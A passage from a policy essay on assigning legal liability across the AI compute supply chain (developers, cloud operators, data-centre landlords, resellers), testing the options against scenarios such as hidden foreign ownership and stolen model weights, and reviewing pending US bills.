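- A securer protects the building, the hardware and the network, and so helps to protect the developer's weights.
- A record keeper stores information about who used how much compute.
- A verifier checks customers' identities and, in general terms, what kind of work they are doing.
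- An enforcer cuts off customers that break the rules, such as a company training a model without a licence that the law requires.

They treat reporting to the government separately. An operator would usually keep its records and hand them over only when the law required it, though regulators might want advance notice of very large training runs. One of their precedents is airlines, which must identify passengers, keep records and refuse to board some people.

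Heim and colleagues want these roles to complement rules on developers. The proposal fits a short chain better than a long one. It covers firms that rent out hardware for customers to run their own work, but not services that sell access to a finished model. O would therefore be a verifier when C rents chips, but not when C sends questions to D's model on the same machines. The proposal also does not make clear what role a landlord like L would have.

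Some newer measures take the same approach. Section 744.24, the US remote-access rule, often requires the operator to get the licence, and the pending Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the rental itself. The policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, supports giving BIS this power but criticizes the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure as too narrow.

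Alternatively, each firm could be responsible for the next one in the chain. American telephone rules and European data-protection law work roughly this way, and the US cloud proposal of 2024 would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. Each firm would only have to investigate a company it has a contract with, and could stop dealing with that company if what it found was unsatisfactory.

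A government could also require the middleman to hold a licence, as the United States and Britain do for many arms deals. The regulator could then penalise a reseller with no assets by revoking its licence. The closest current idea in AI is a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), leading AI companies have proposed one, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed it with the industry. However, this body would oversee the development of frontier models, not their resale.

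The last model is joint liability, under which a victim can claim the whole loss from any firm in the chain and the firms then settle the shares between themselves. The victim does not have to work out which firm was at fault in a chain that outsiders cannot see. The GDPR already applies this rule to controllers and processors that are responsible for the same harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, applies it to makers of software and components. If an injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, the directive also lets them claim from a distributor that fails to name its supplier within a month. A distributor can therefore be liable because it does not know its supplier, whereas under section 744.24 an operator's lack of knowledge can mean that it does not need a licence.

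### Three failures

For the test, assume that D and the firm that supplied O's chips are American. O and L have valuable property in the third country. R has little money and its registered office is in a fourth country, and C is a shell company. Three things then go wrong:

- **Hidden parent.** C rents 1,000 H100s through R without revealing that its parent is in Shenzhen, and O has no licence.
- **Stolen weights.** One of L's guards lets in a thief, who copies D's weights from O's machines. Criminals use the copy to attack a hospital, which loses €50 million.
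- **Harmful use.** C, with an ordinary account at R, uses D's model to prepare a similar attack.

The thief and C would be liable under every model if anyone could find them, so the table covers only the other firms.

| | Hidden parent | Stolen weights | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable if the top firm answers | Chip supplier | D | D |
| Liable if the operator answers | O | O | O |
| Liable if each link answers for the next | R for C, O for R, chip supplier for O | D for O, O for L | R for C, O for R, D for O |
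| Liable if the middleman needs a licence | R, or O if it supplied an unlicensed R | No additional firm, since R never held the weights | R, or O if it supplied an unlicensed R |
| Liable if all links are jointly liable | Every firm | Every firm | Every firm |
| Who could have known | R by asking C; O by asking R | L about the guard; O about the copying | O from the text, under R's name; R from C's account |
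| Whom a court can reach | The supplier in the United States; O at home | D in the United States; O and L at home | D in the United States; O at home |

**The hidden parent.** R can do the checking at the lowest cost but has a strong reason not to. At $2 an hour, 1,000 chips bring in about $17.5 million a year, and a 5% margin would give R about $876,000. If R has $50,000 in the bank, a fine can't take more than that. Making each link answer for the next gives the duty to the right firm but leaves it with little reason to comply. A licence would help if R wanted to stay in business, but not if C's parent had set R up for this one deal.

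Holding O responsible for R's checks works best here, because O has more to lose and can demand C's papers before switching anything on. But O needs a defence for cases where it inspected R's files and R had forged them. Without that defence, O would probably stop selling through small resellers.

The chip supplier is easier for an American court to reach but is three contracts away from C. It would probably respond by making customer lists a condition of sale. Strict liability would also end arguments about what the supplier knew, such as the one over Nvidia chips going to China through Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had been unaware of those chips. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness".

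**The stolen weights.** The hospital would do best under joint liability. Suppose a court found L 60% at fault, O 30% and D 10%. The hospital could collect the whole €50 million from D, which could then claim €30 million from L and €15 million from O. If L had only €5 million, D would end up paying €30 million despite being only 10% at fault. If each firm owed only its own share and L still had only €5 million, the hospital would collect €25 million and bear the rest itself.

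This seems harsh on D, but D chose the host and knew what the file could do. Under a non-delegable duty on D, the hospital could recover its losses just as well as under joint liability, and it would need to sue only one firm. But L would have little reason to train its guards unless D could recover the money from O, and O from L, which caps on damages usually prevent. O and L should therefore also have direct duties for the parts they control, once they know the building holds a frontier model.

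Under any of these proposals, the hospital would still have to prove that the criminals used D's model and not one with published weights, and the attack might leave no evidence of which they used.

**The harmful use.** O has the text in its logs under R's name, but R is the one who knows C's name, and R may never have seen the text. If O were liable for everything its customers did with the model, it would have reason to close any account its software flagged, even though most flags are wrong when harmful requests are rare. If D were liable, it might demand customers' logs, but many customers buy through a cloud platform specifically to keep those logs from D.

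Making each firm answer for its own part would be more sensible. D would answer for the model's safeguards, O for acting on cases its staff had confirmed, and R for naming the customer within a day, as American carriers must in a traceback.

### Objections and replies

Critics of broad duties argue that firms can't be responsible for what they can't see. L does not know what O's machines are doing, so making L jointly liable for C's ownership would raise its insurance bill without preventing anything. Supporters can reply that visibility depends partly on contracts. O knows nothing about C because it lets R buy without naming anyone, and liability would give O a reason to change that. This reply works well for O and sometimes for D, but it works poorly for L, which could learn about C only by collecting its tenant's customer files, and those files could then be stolen from L too. The GDPR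 exempts a firm from liability if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the harm, and joint liability for compute would need a similar exemption.

Shared duties can also lead each firm to leave the work to the others. If five firms each had an independent 30% chance of checking C, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. If each firm's chance fell to 5% because it assumed another had checked, that figure would drop to 23%. Defenders of joint liability answer that firms liable for all the damages will agree in advance who does the checking. D, O and L might do so, since they sign long contracts with each other, but R may have opened its account online in ten minutes. A non-delegable duty handles this better, because one named firm stays answerable no matter who does the work.

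Cost is a more serious problem for small operators. A $2 million annual compliance programme takes 0.02% of the revenue of an operator with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $20 million. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover only providers with large AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The limit in section 744.24 is much lower. A customer can exceed it by renting 759 H100s for a month, which costs about $1.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

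Exempting small operators would send dishonest customers to them, so it would be better to base the duty on the size of the rental than on the size of the seller. A public register of resellers that had passed an inspection would also help, because a small operator could rely on it instead of investigating each reseller itself.

Finally, customers may leave for providers outside American control. Heim and colleagues accept that AI work could move to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. Egan and Heim warned that American providers could lose market share under a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, while China developed its own technology or found access elsewhere. Customers do seem to respond to oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models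 mainly on Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. It thought they probably preferred third countries because the American government can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

Those companies moved but kept using American chips, so a duty attached to the chips can still reach them. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that BIS already had the power to set conditions on cloud use in chip export licences, but had not historically used it. This argument holds only while the alternatives to American chips are worse, and every new duty makes those alternatives a little more attractive. It doesn't apply to duties on developers, because a customer that dislikes D's terms can switch to a foreign model or one with published weights.

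### The proposals in Washington

Three bills on frontier AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three place responsibility mainly on the developer.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which she has since revised. That version defined a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have had to publish a safety framework covering the security of their weights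 and undergo a yearly audit. Unlike under California's law, theft of weights would have been a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. The largest developers would also have had to hire a licensed verifier, which could subcontract specialised work but would have remained fully responsible for it. This non-delegable duty applies to the verifiers, not the firms in the chain. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

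Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would therefore license the model but not the intermediaries that resell it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That is the clearest form of supplier liability, but it may not cover the harmful use in the test, because C intended the attack and the model did what C asked. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

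The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Each company would answer for its own conduct, and an auditor would check it. Google runs a cloud business and Nvidia supplies the chips, but none of the six is a landlord, a neocloud or mainly a reseller.

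None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe in the three bills applies to a firm just because it hosts a model or rents out chips. The duties would cover Google because it trains frontier models, but they would not cover O, although the bills could still affect it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have ordered D to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. D would have needed a contract that let it switch off the copy on O's machines immediately, or D could have been fined for O's delay.

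S. 5616, a bill introduced in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress, defined a "covered data center" as machines in one place with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations. If that is a rate per second, it is the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the number that triggers section 744.24.

Senator Mark Warner's package of July 2026 would bind hosts directly. King & Spalding describe a bill that would require data centres drawing 25 megawatts or more to disclose their electricity and water use, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day for knowing failures. The bill would not require them to identify their tenants or customers, but it would cancel any confidentiality clause that prevented a landlord or utility from supplying the required information. A similar provision would be useful for customer checks, since R could otherwise refuse to name C by citing a confidentiality clause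 in their contract.
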